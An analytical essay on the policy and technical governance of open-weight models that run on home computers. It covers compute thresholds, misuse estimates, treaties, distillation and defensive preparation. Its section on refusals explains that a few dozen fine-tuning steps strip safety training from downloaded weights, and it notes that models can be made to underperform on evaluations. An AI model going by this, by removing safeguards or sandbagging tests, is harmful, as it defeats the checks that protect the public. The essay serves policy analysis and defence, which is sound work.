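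The AI Act has looser rules for open-source models below its threshold. A developer who publishes a model under a free licence can skip some of the technical documentation, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to a model classified as a systemic risk. The European Commission can classify a model this way even if it is below the threshold, if it judges the model capable enough. The strictest rules can therefore apply to a small model, but the Commission would have to classify it individually, preferably before the developer published the weights.

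A good local model falls below both thresholds. The earlier example of a 27B model took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is 58% of the European figure and 6% of the American one. Its developer could train it on 62 trillion tokens before reaching 10²⁵. Much larger models can also stay below the line if they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, but even if all 45 trillion training tokens used 16 billion of them, the sum is only

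6 × (16 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

before any later training.

Fixed thresholds also cover less as training gets more efficient. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the gain at about sixfold a year. At that pace, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴

in two years, or about half as much as the 27B example. It might still need a bigger model than a home computer can hold, since training compute and size are different things. But no American threshold would apply to it.

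The American threshold may already be too high. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) said that this total includes the later stages of training, and called the low figure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest Claude models may have needed more, and guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the first version of Claude Fable 5. Nesov thought that newer methods might cut this to about 10²⁶, in which case a similar model trained today would only just reach the American threshold.

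Governments could lower the thresholds, but they would have to keep lowering them. Training the 27B example costs about $4 million, assuming that H100 cards run at peak speed and rent for $2.50 an hour each. If training became six times more efficient each year, an equally capable model would cost about $110,000 after two years. A threshold low enough to cover that model would also apply to many universities and small companies.

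In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the suggestion but saw drawbacks in using loss. Loss does not reflect later training, so a limit on it could have missed the improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai credited entirely to further training of the same base model. Regulators could instead test what a finished model can do, but this requires expert staff and constantly updated tests, and a dishonest developer could make a model do badly on them.

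The best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can calculate how much compute a model will use before training starts, when nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. The thresholds are also meant for the most capable models, so excluding a 27B model is a failure only if small models are dangerous enough to need rules too.

### Harm that needs little computing power

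In *Small models, big threats*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) argues that rules based on computing power leave a serious gap for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face. Each score was an average over six tests, including tests of mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models that scored above a given threshold and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a threshold of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year. The highest score on the leaderboard was only 52%, so the result mostly applies to models of middling ability. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned models for these tests.

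Puri then estimated the hardware needed for four kinds of harmful campaign, each based on a real case:

| Campaign | Real case | What the models would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | Ubiquiti, which lost over $46 million in 2015 | About 10 emails to each of 1,000 employees in two weeks |
| Political posts from fake accounts | A network of 13,000 automated accounts around the Brexit vote | About 65,000 posts in two weeks |
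| Fake nude images for extortion | The DeepNude app of 2019 | About 100,000 images in a month |
| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | Scams reported in 2023 | Live conversation, with a reply in one or two seconds |

Puri measured how much work a graphics card did to run small text, image and speech models. Puri then ran many simulations with varied assumptions and widened the resulting ranges by a factor of ten in each direction. Much of the range for every campaign fell within the capacity of one Nvidia V100, an old data-centre card, or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip. Neither was under American export controls. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, had more capacity than even the highest estimates required.

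The speeds of local models support this. An RTX 3090 running a 27B model at 44 tokens per second could write all 65,000 posts in about 31 hours if each post is 75 tokens long.

Tighter limits on computing power would also restrict legitimate users. Puri reported that five ordinary uses of AI each needed more computation than any of the harmful campaigns. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins took 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations, and training a system that recommends products took 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹.

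The claim seems too broad, however. A 7B model needs about 14 billion operations per token, so writing the political posts would take about 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations. Puri's estimates for transcribing a day of calls at a call centre (at most 10¹⁴) and screening a company's email for fraud (at most 10¹⁵) are far lower. But the policy conclusion still holds, because a limit that blocked the posts would also block the protein research, and an RTX 5090 at peak speed can do 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations in under six minutes.

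The simulation shows that a criminal could generate the material, which is only part of a successful campaign. For the email fraud, Puri assumes that the attacker already controls the necessary company accounts. Puri also acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough for all four campaigns, but one study that Puri cites provides some evidence that they are. In it, open models as small as 7B were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group. The paper is strong evidence that chip controls can't stop fraud and propaganda, but it provides much less evidence about whether they could prevent the most serious harms.

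Puri considers the objection that limits on computing power at least keep campaigns small. That is true of mass surveillance and drone swarms, which do more harm with more computation. But the Brexit campaign needed little computation, and designing a single dangerous pathogen might also need little.

Chip controls can still slow the companies that train local models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls work only if they are applied at the right points before publication. One gap in the controls is that a Chinese company can rent chips abroad that it isn't allowed to import. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, links to a November 2026 analysis predicting that a new American rule on this remote access will slow China's AI. Chinese companies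 publish many of the best open-weight models, so chip controls could delay the models people can download, even if the controls don't cover gaming computers.

### A treaty that leaves home computers alone

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose much stricter limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training, tracks AI chips and restricts research. Its limits would affect home users as follows:

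| Proposed rule | Limit | Compared with home use |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training runs | Above 10²⁴ operations | The 27B example is nearly six times over |
| Ban on further training of existing models | Above 10²³ | A 10-million-token adjustment of a 27B model takes 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Approval and monitoring of training | Above 10²² | An RTX 5090 at peak speed takes about 18 months to get there |
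| Chips only in monitored facilities | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | About 75 RTX 5090s by speed, or 40 by memory |

The draft deliberately exempts home computers. Scher and colleagues set the limit at sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. On optimistic assumptions, a group of chips at the limit would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Smaller groups would also be harder to find, since intelligence agencies can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 such chips but might struggle with one that has fewer than 100. The draft lets people keep using open-weight models that are already public, because Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to prevent it.

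This exemption is safe only while training a dangerous model takes far more computing power than a home computer has. An RTX 5090 has about 1/75 of the computing power the treaty allows outside monitored facilities. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, then in about four years one card will be able to train what the largest unmonitored group of chips can train now. If it becomes six times as efficient each year, this will take less than two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect consumer computers to "eventually become dangerous" if this trend continues. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

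Scher and colleagues propose to stop the trend by restricting research on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, methods for training across many unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Under the treaty, work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, keep track of their employment and protect whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development.

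Steven Byrnes worries that someone might discover a new algorithm that turns ordinary computers into general intelligences. Of the controls discussed here, only research restrictions are aimed at that possibility, and they would be hard to enforce in that case. Scher and colleagues admit that work on a different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

It is unclear whether the draft treaty would restrict combining existing models, for example with a new scaffold for a thousand local agents. Its definition of frontier methods leaves out techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting, but its commentary also counts better algorithms for running models as progress to be stopped. The treaty mainly controls training, and Scher and colleagues say that governments would need more invasive controls if a finished model could cause a catastrophe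 just by running. They judged in August 2025, before GLM-5.3 and the other models of 2026 came out, that existing models did not seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence.

The restrictions would have serious drawbacks. Governments would monitor scientists and ban some publications, and the public would lose whatever benefits better AI could have brought. American law offers a partial precedent, since it treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the current AI race is more likely to end in tyranny, because a few people at one company might control a superintelligence. They also say that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist.

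The AI Futures Project's rival plan, *AI 2040*, treats research in the opposite way. Governments would delay superintelligence until 2040 but make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. According to backslashN, the reasoning is that publishing better methods is safe as long as governments monitor every group of chips large enough to use them dangerously. Anthropic's disclosure weakens that assumption, because less computing power may be enough for dangerous use. Another LessWrong user concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers had expected, so a pause couldn't last as long. Public research would also let the developers of small models adopt every improvement immediately.

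### Cutting small models off from large ones

Governments and companies could also slow the progress of local models by limiting distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. If the developers of the strongest models keep other companies from collecting those answers, small models should improve more slowly.

Limits on training compute do little here, because distillation needs so little of it. Suppose that a developer collects a million worked answers of 5,000 tokens each and trains an existing 27B model on them. By the usual rule, this takes

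6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.1 × 10²⁰ operations,

which is less than a tenth of the amount that even the MIRI treaty would monitor. One RTX 5090 at peak speed could do it in about 45 days, if the work fitted in its memory. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, the answers would cost $250,000, so most of the effort goes into obtaining them. The provider of the larger model is therefore in the best position to intervene.

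Providers have begun to act against distillation. In October 2026, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). The company stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which can expose a model's reasoning, and strengthened the separation between its older and newer models. The following month, OpenAI published an account of how it combats distillation. These measures inconvenience some honest developers, and a determined buyer can spread a million requests over a thousand accounts, so that each makes only a thousand.

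How much this slows local models depends on how much open-weight developers rely on American models. A joint congressional report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese ones. The committee has a political interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion can be tested. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation and the new defences work, their models should fall further behind during 2027.

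The best counterargument is that small models can also learn from large open-weight ones. DeepSeek did this in January 2025, when it used R1 to improve a 32B Qwen model. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can collect as many of its answers as they like. Protecting closed models therefore slows the progress of local models mainly by slowing the progress of the large open-weight models they learn from. Small models can still learn from large models whose weights are already public, though the abilities of those large models limit how far a small model can improve by copying them.

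### Rules on releasing weights

Governments could act when a model is released, after training and before copies spread, but so far they mostly haven't. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found in *Beyond the Binary* that there was no common standard for deciding when a developer may safely publish an advanced model. One company could judge a model too dangerous to release while another published a similar one after minimal testing. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence forbade military use, but people in China allegedly used its models for military purposes.

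In the United States, the main pre-release check mostly concerns closed models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release, and on 4 August the White House showed companies a framework for doing this. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, people who knew the framework's contents told American media that developers of closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would be asked to submit them voluntarily. American open-weight models were exempt at first, though the government might include them after a jump in capability. More than two months after showing companies the framework, the White House still hadn't published it, and Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the range of models covered was still unclear.

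If those accounts are right, the arrangement is backwards in one respect, because it exempts open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. The exemption makes more sense if the government cares most about the strongest models, which are closed.

In August, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House's list of 15 critical technologies includes crypto but not open-weight AI. American politicians have argued more about where open-weight models come from than about whether anyone should publish them. In July, while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. The signatories included chipmakers, cloud companies and investors, and none sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other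 companies sign open-weights letter*), so both groups took positions that suited their businesses.

By mid-October the government had not imposed a general ban. Zhou describes a narrower response, with limits on government purchasing, technical defences against distillation and support for American alternatives. The House report's first recommendation is also to build an American alternative, and its second is to find out which Chinese models are already in use. Its foreword compares these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American phone companies kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later paid billions to remove it. Engineers could find and remove the equipment, but nobody can list every private computer that holds a 17 GB model file.

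The EU regulates open-weight models through the AI Act and has added a voluntary code of practice for developers. Because developers can't easily monitor a model after publishing its weights, the code emphasises safeguards, documentation and warnings before release. Özcan and colleagues note that the French developer Mistral had reportedly agreed to follow it.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. According to Özcan and colleagues, they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with the dangers of advanced systems. The House report, which comes from a rival government, describes open-weight releases as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, backed by state policy and money. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 shows that a Chinese developer can hold back weights for safety reasons, but the company decided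 this itself.

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers publish more of a model only as they show that it is safe. This would leave most small models unrestricted and concentrate on the few that might do serious harm. Regulators would need tests reliable enough to base these decisions on, and current tests often aren't. Regulators would also have to consider what other people could make from a model. A large model might pass because few criminals can afford to run it, but someone could then use it to train a small model that runs on a gaming graphics card.

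### The case for openness

Restricting the release of weights would also take a valuable tool away from many people who do no harm. Privacy is the clearest benefit of a local model. A doctor can summarise patients' notes, or a lawyer can summarise a confidential contract, without sending them to another company. A provider also cannot raise the price of a local model or withdraw it.

Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, argue more broadly from the history of software. Linux, which anyone can use and modify, challenged Microsoft's Windows and now runs most cloud computers. Free software also let students learn by changing real programs and let founders start companies without paying for licences. Lambert and Xu think open-weight models do the same in AI, where they see Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly that is rapidly concentrating power. They point out that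 Anthropic reduced its best model's abilities when people used it to improve other companies' models, a risk that customers with downloaded weights don't face.

Research depends on open weights too, including safety research such as the Fudan and Palisade studies of models that copy themselves. Academics can look inside an open-weight model, retrain it and repeat each other's experiments without the developer's permission. A ban on publishing weights would make it harder for outsiders to check what companies say about the dangers.

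The analogy with software is weaker on security. Lambert and Xu argue that openness makes models safer because more people can find and fix their faults. That works for the programs that run a model, but nobody can read 27 billion parameters the way a programmer reads a faulty line of code, and a corrected version doesn't replace the copies people already have. Lambert and Xu do accept that the security of open models near the frontier deserves watching.

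People on both sides also worry about concentrated power. Scher and colleagues want to stop superintelligence partly because a handful of people might control it, while Lambert and Xu want to give more people access to AI. Publishing weights spreads power only to a limited extent, because the owner of a data centre can run many thousands of copies of a model for every one that runs on a home computer. The economic benefits are also uncertain. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but they found little research on open-weight AI in particular.

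### If only one country restricts

Anyone with an internet connection can download a model published in any country. A country that bans releases can at most delay people's access until a developer elsewhere publishes an equally good model.

An American ban on releasing weights would currently achieve very little. The strongest American open-weight model in some time, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026 and scored about 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Lambert. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored in the low 40s, so the best downloadable model would stay available. A Chinese ban would also have a small effect, because Ergo would remain available and scored only a few points lower. Neither ban would make much difference to what a gaming computer can run, because Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and the American Inkling 2 Mini both scored 20. Lambert and Xu add that an American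 ban would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

A country could also forbid its residents to use foreign models. Large companies would probably obey, because they have lawyers and auditors. A criminal could still download a model from abroad or copy it from a friend's drive, so the ban would mostly restrict people who wouldn't have misused the models.

A country with the leading laboratories can do more by slowing them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused frontier development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It might take longer if Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, because they would have no newer American models to learn from. If the United States and China agreed to pause, without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. During that time the best local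 models would probably still improve, because their developers could keep learning from large models that are already public.

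## Reducing harm after models have spread

If governments can't keep capable models off home computers, people have to limit the harm in other ways. Developers can build safeguards into the weights, so that every copy has them. These safeguards now work fairly well for some kinds of scientific knowledge but do little about hacking. Everyone else can use the months before an ability spreads to prepare for it. Such preparation has helped companies that control their own software much more than the volunteers who maintain free software.

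### Why refusals come off

In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text and picks up most of what it knows. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This second stage mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described such training as a "wrapper" around the model's abilities. A little more training, on examples of a model complying with harmful requests, undoes the refusal training.

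Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that retraining has consistently undone such training within dozens of steps. In each step, the software reads a small batch of text and adjusts the weights once. Fifty steps, each with 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, come to about 1.6 million tokens. An RTX 5090 at peak speed would take about 21 minutes to train a 27B model on that much text. Many people don't need to do this themselves, because others have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

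Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when it reads dangerous text but not when it reads ordinary text. Other methods train the model to withstand simulated attacks. The inventors of such methods often report that the safeguards survive retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best result that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps of retraining. That can also amount to thousands of examples, since 300 steps of 16 examples use 4,800, and a hobbyist could do either amount of retraining. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

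Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard. A developer can only hope to make the work expensive.

### Leaving dangerous material out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training documents. They chose biology related to biological weapons, and tested the model's knowledge of it with a public set of questions that are relevant but harmless in themselves. The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and passed any document with fewer than two of them. This took little computation and cleared about 91% of the documents. A small language model then read the rest and decided which to remove, using 0.83% as much computation as training the main model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the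 word search had caught.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the dangerous topics, the filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could see all the answers, perhaps because it is easy to do well on multiple-choice tests without knowing the subject. On the original test, always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46%.

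Filtering also remained effective after O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the missing topics, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still had much less knowledge of those topics than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking failed much sooner. It failed even when the retraining used ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a company that adapted the model to its own documents could remove the safeguard by accident.

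| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on harmless text | Holds | Fails quickly |
| Further training on the missing topics | Holds for 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Further training and a passage together | Fails | Fails |

A model with both defences did better than one with either alone, but it too failed against the last attack. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training text. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it sometimes raised the model's score.

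They are cautious about how much protection 10,000 training steps gives. Their attack took 17 hours on two data-centre cards. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, an RTX 5090 at peak speed could put a 27B model through the same amount of text in under three days, if the job fitted in its memory. Finding good text to train on may be the larger obstacle. The test and its collection of papers cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But one group could pay for this and publish the retrained model, which others could then use without paying to retrain it themselves.

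Later evidence on filtering is mixed. Casper and colleagues report that it works when developers remove an entire field of science or engineering. It works poorly for narrow topics, and for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crimes, which a model can show without special knowledge. OpenAI tested one filter on gpt-oss and found it ineffective, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to say why.

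Hacking is particularly hard to address by filtering training data, because fixing a software flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it. A model trained without material about flaws would also be worse at programming. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Filtering is therefore most promising for biology and least promising for hacking, where the evidence of danger from open-weight models is strongest.

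### What suits a local model

Data filtering fits local models best of the methods tested so far. The experiments used models that almost any gaming card can run, since a 6.9B model takes up about 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Filtering adds little cost and doesn't rely on outside software that an owner could switch off. The *Singapore Consensus*, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), describes data filtering as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

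However, the experimental models were much less advanced than current ones. A 27B model trained on 36 trillion tokens would use about 65 times as much text, which leaves more chances for filtering to miss something. Distillation could also restore some of the missing biology knowledge if the larger model has it, so a developer would have to filter that model's answers too.

Web search is another weakness, because the filtered models answered well when the prompt contained the relevant passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage could also read it without a model's help. But a novice may not understand the passage or know what to search for. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject searches as well as one that has it.

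Other methods work poorly for local models. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers and monitor how people use the rest, but the model isn't local until the developer publishes that part too. Hidden marks in the weights could help investigators identify a model, but common modifications often make the marks undetectable, including the quantization that most home users need. A trial with selected users before release works for a model of any size, but it ends when the developer publishes the weights.

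Few developers report using any of this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the ten most downloaded families of language models from 2025:

| Safeguard | Families that mention it |
|---|---|
| Removing unsafe training data | 6 of 10 |
| Testing the model after hostile retraining | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Training to resist tampering | None |
| Release in stages | None |
| Tracing copies of the model | None |

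Alibaba wrote one to three sentences about data filtering for Qwen3, and DeepSeek didn't mention it for R1. Developers may filter their data without saying so, and practice may have improved since the October 2025 count. Still, home users already have many models that are not known to have this safeguard.

### Who gets an ability, and when

Even without published weights, abilities spread as training gets cheaper. Training a program to sort photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023).

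The terms "access effect" and "performance effect" come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance. This benefits the largest developers too, so by the time others reach the leaders' earlier level of performance, the leaders have advanced further.

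Suppose a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to train, and the cost falls sixfold each year. A company with $3 million can train one after about two years, and a person with $3,000 can after nearly six. By then, the original developer's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $3.3 trillion at the start. The largest developers therefore tend to discover each new danger first, which gives them a chance to warn everyone else.

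This example assumes that people can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues note that publishing weights removes this barrier at once. The person with $3,000 then only has to wait for a developer to publish a good enough model that fits on a home computer. Judging by the evidence on capability lag, that takes about six to twelve months, and perhaps longer for difficult tasks.

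The leaders' advantage also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget barely improves accuracy there. A ceiling could help defenders if a piece of software had no flaws left that any model could find, because attackers would then gain nothing by catching up.

### Toner's case for adapting

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by Helen Toner, distinguishes between policies aimed at the most advanced AI systems and policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. A government can monitor the most advanced systems by concentrating on a few enormous data centres. But to stop terrorists from getting AI help with a weapon, it has to control one particular ability indefinitely, while the computing power that ability requires keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a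 bomb needed less uranium every year, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting the spread of AI gets less feasible as more developers appear, and that it also blocks good uses. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says that controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly even though enriched uranium gave inspectors something physical to control.

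Toner proposes treating the lag between frontier and widely available models as an "adaptation buffer", when society knows what is coming and can prepare. To prepare for hacking, society could train the operators of power and water systems, build the newest models into defensive software, and plan for recovery. To prepare for biological threats, it could screen DNA orders, store protective equipment, monitor for new diseases, and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting dangerous abilities earlier.

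Toner acknowledges limits to the argument. The buffer could be too short, or a new technique, such as a better scaffold or more attempts per task, could suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking. Toner is also much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

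### One ability against the clock

The buffer is only useful if defenders can finish their work within it. Take the ability to find serious software flaws and turn them into working attacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's early-access programme for defenders, reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average. Allow two more weeks beforehand to check and report it. For a flaw that a defender finds on the first day, the dates would be:

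| Event | Months after a frontier model gains the ability |
|---|---|
| The software's developers release a fix | 1 |
| Users who update monthly have all installed it | 2 |
| Downloadable models have the same ability | 6 to 12 |
| Users who update yearly have all installed it | 13 |

Monthly updaters are safe with months to spare under either lag. Some yearly updaters are exposed for up to seven months under the shorter lag and up to one month under the longer one.

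Defenders don't get to most flaws on the first day. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after it is fixed, whichever comes first. If a defender finds a flaw in month four and the fix takes the full 90 days, the fix arrives in month seven. If attackers get the same ability six months after defenders, they will have had it for a month by then.

A published fix can also shorten the buffer, because its clues may let an attacker with a weaker model exploit a flaw they could not have found alone. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such clues into working attacks. Free software is especially exposed, since anyone can read each change as its developers make it. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), the guest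 describes fixes that developers have added to a project's main code but not to the versions people use.

DNA screening takes longer to arrange because every seller in every country has to adopt it. A person who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence may need to order pieces of DNA, and the seller can use software to compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, included screening rules. In July 2026, 33 months later, Bengio and colleagues still listed worldwide screening as a priority. A buffer of six to twelve months is far too short for this unless governments start well before the dangerous model exists.

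### Where defenders can stay ahead

Some people expect defenders to stay safe because their models will always be stronger than the ones attackers can download. Project Glasswing is the best test of this so far, and it began well. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Companies using Anthropic's separate scanning tool, which runs on the weaker Opus 4.7, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed mainly to companies fixing their own code.

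Free software, which much of the internet depends on, has been far slower. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws it has looked for there. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared it with a critical count by the security company VulnCheck. The dashboard's figures for 2 November were:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security companies | 6,376 |
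| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed in the software | 629 |

Nearly seven months after the project began, only about one in eight reported flaws had a fix, a rate of about three fixes a day. GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks, had been available to download for two months by then. The buffer before a model with similar ability could be downloaded lasted less than five months, and most of the known flaws were still unfixed when it ended.

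Sources disagree on the number of fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives 217, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeated that figure. KIberblick explains that 217 is the number with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's records, while 629 includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. Neither number covers what partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells data about flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so both have an interest in how the project looks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had complained in June that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders would need to judge the project.

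Checking a report, writing a fix and making sure it breaks nothing else now takes longer than finding the flaw. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. False alarms add to their work. The outside companies judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be real, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix, and the companies checked only a sixth of the total. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck, and rated six as minor.

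VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally be a sign of success, since attackers have less use for flaws that defenders fix first. More worryingly, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Some of that rise probably comes from record-keeping, but if other people are finding the same flaws independently, attackers can find them too.

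A stronger model also has to find nearly everything. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws that a criminal's model could find, and that defenders fix 95 of them. If the criminal has a 20% chance of finding each remaining flaw, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

If defenders fix 99, it falls to 20%. Most of the benefit comes from the last few fixes, so making half of the fixes gives people much less than half of the protection. Even after all its fixes, Firefox was still open to an attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3.

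Defenders can still stay ahead where one organisation owns the code, has the best model and can update every user quickly, as browser makers can. More organisations are getting that chance. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations would join the first 50. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced wider access to a newer model and a $35 million fund for free software. Money for maintainers may now help more than a better model would.

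### Fast harm, slow defence

A better model helps much less when the defence depends on slow physical work. For example, Pilz and colleagues write that even a very good program for predicting how proteins behave may not easily find a cure for a poison that somebody designed with a slightly weaker program.

An engineered disease would be the worst case. In an invented example, an outbreak starts with 100 cases and doubles every five days, and a vaccine takes 100 days to design, test, manufacture and deliver. By then cases have doubled 20 times, to about 105 million. If a better model saves two weeks of design work, the figure is about 15 million. That is still a catastrophe, and the remaining 86 days are mostly trials and factory work that a model can't do. If stored masks and early detection instead slow the spread so that cases double every ten days, there are about 100,000 cases after the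 full 100 days. Real outbreaks don't grow this steadily, because people change their behaviour, but the comparison shows why preparing beforehand can matter more than having a stronger model afterwards.

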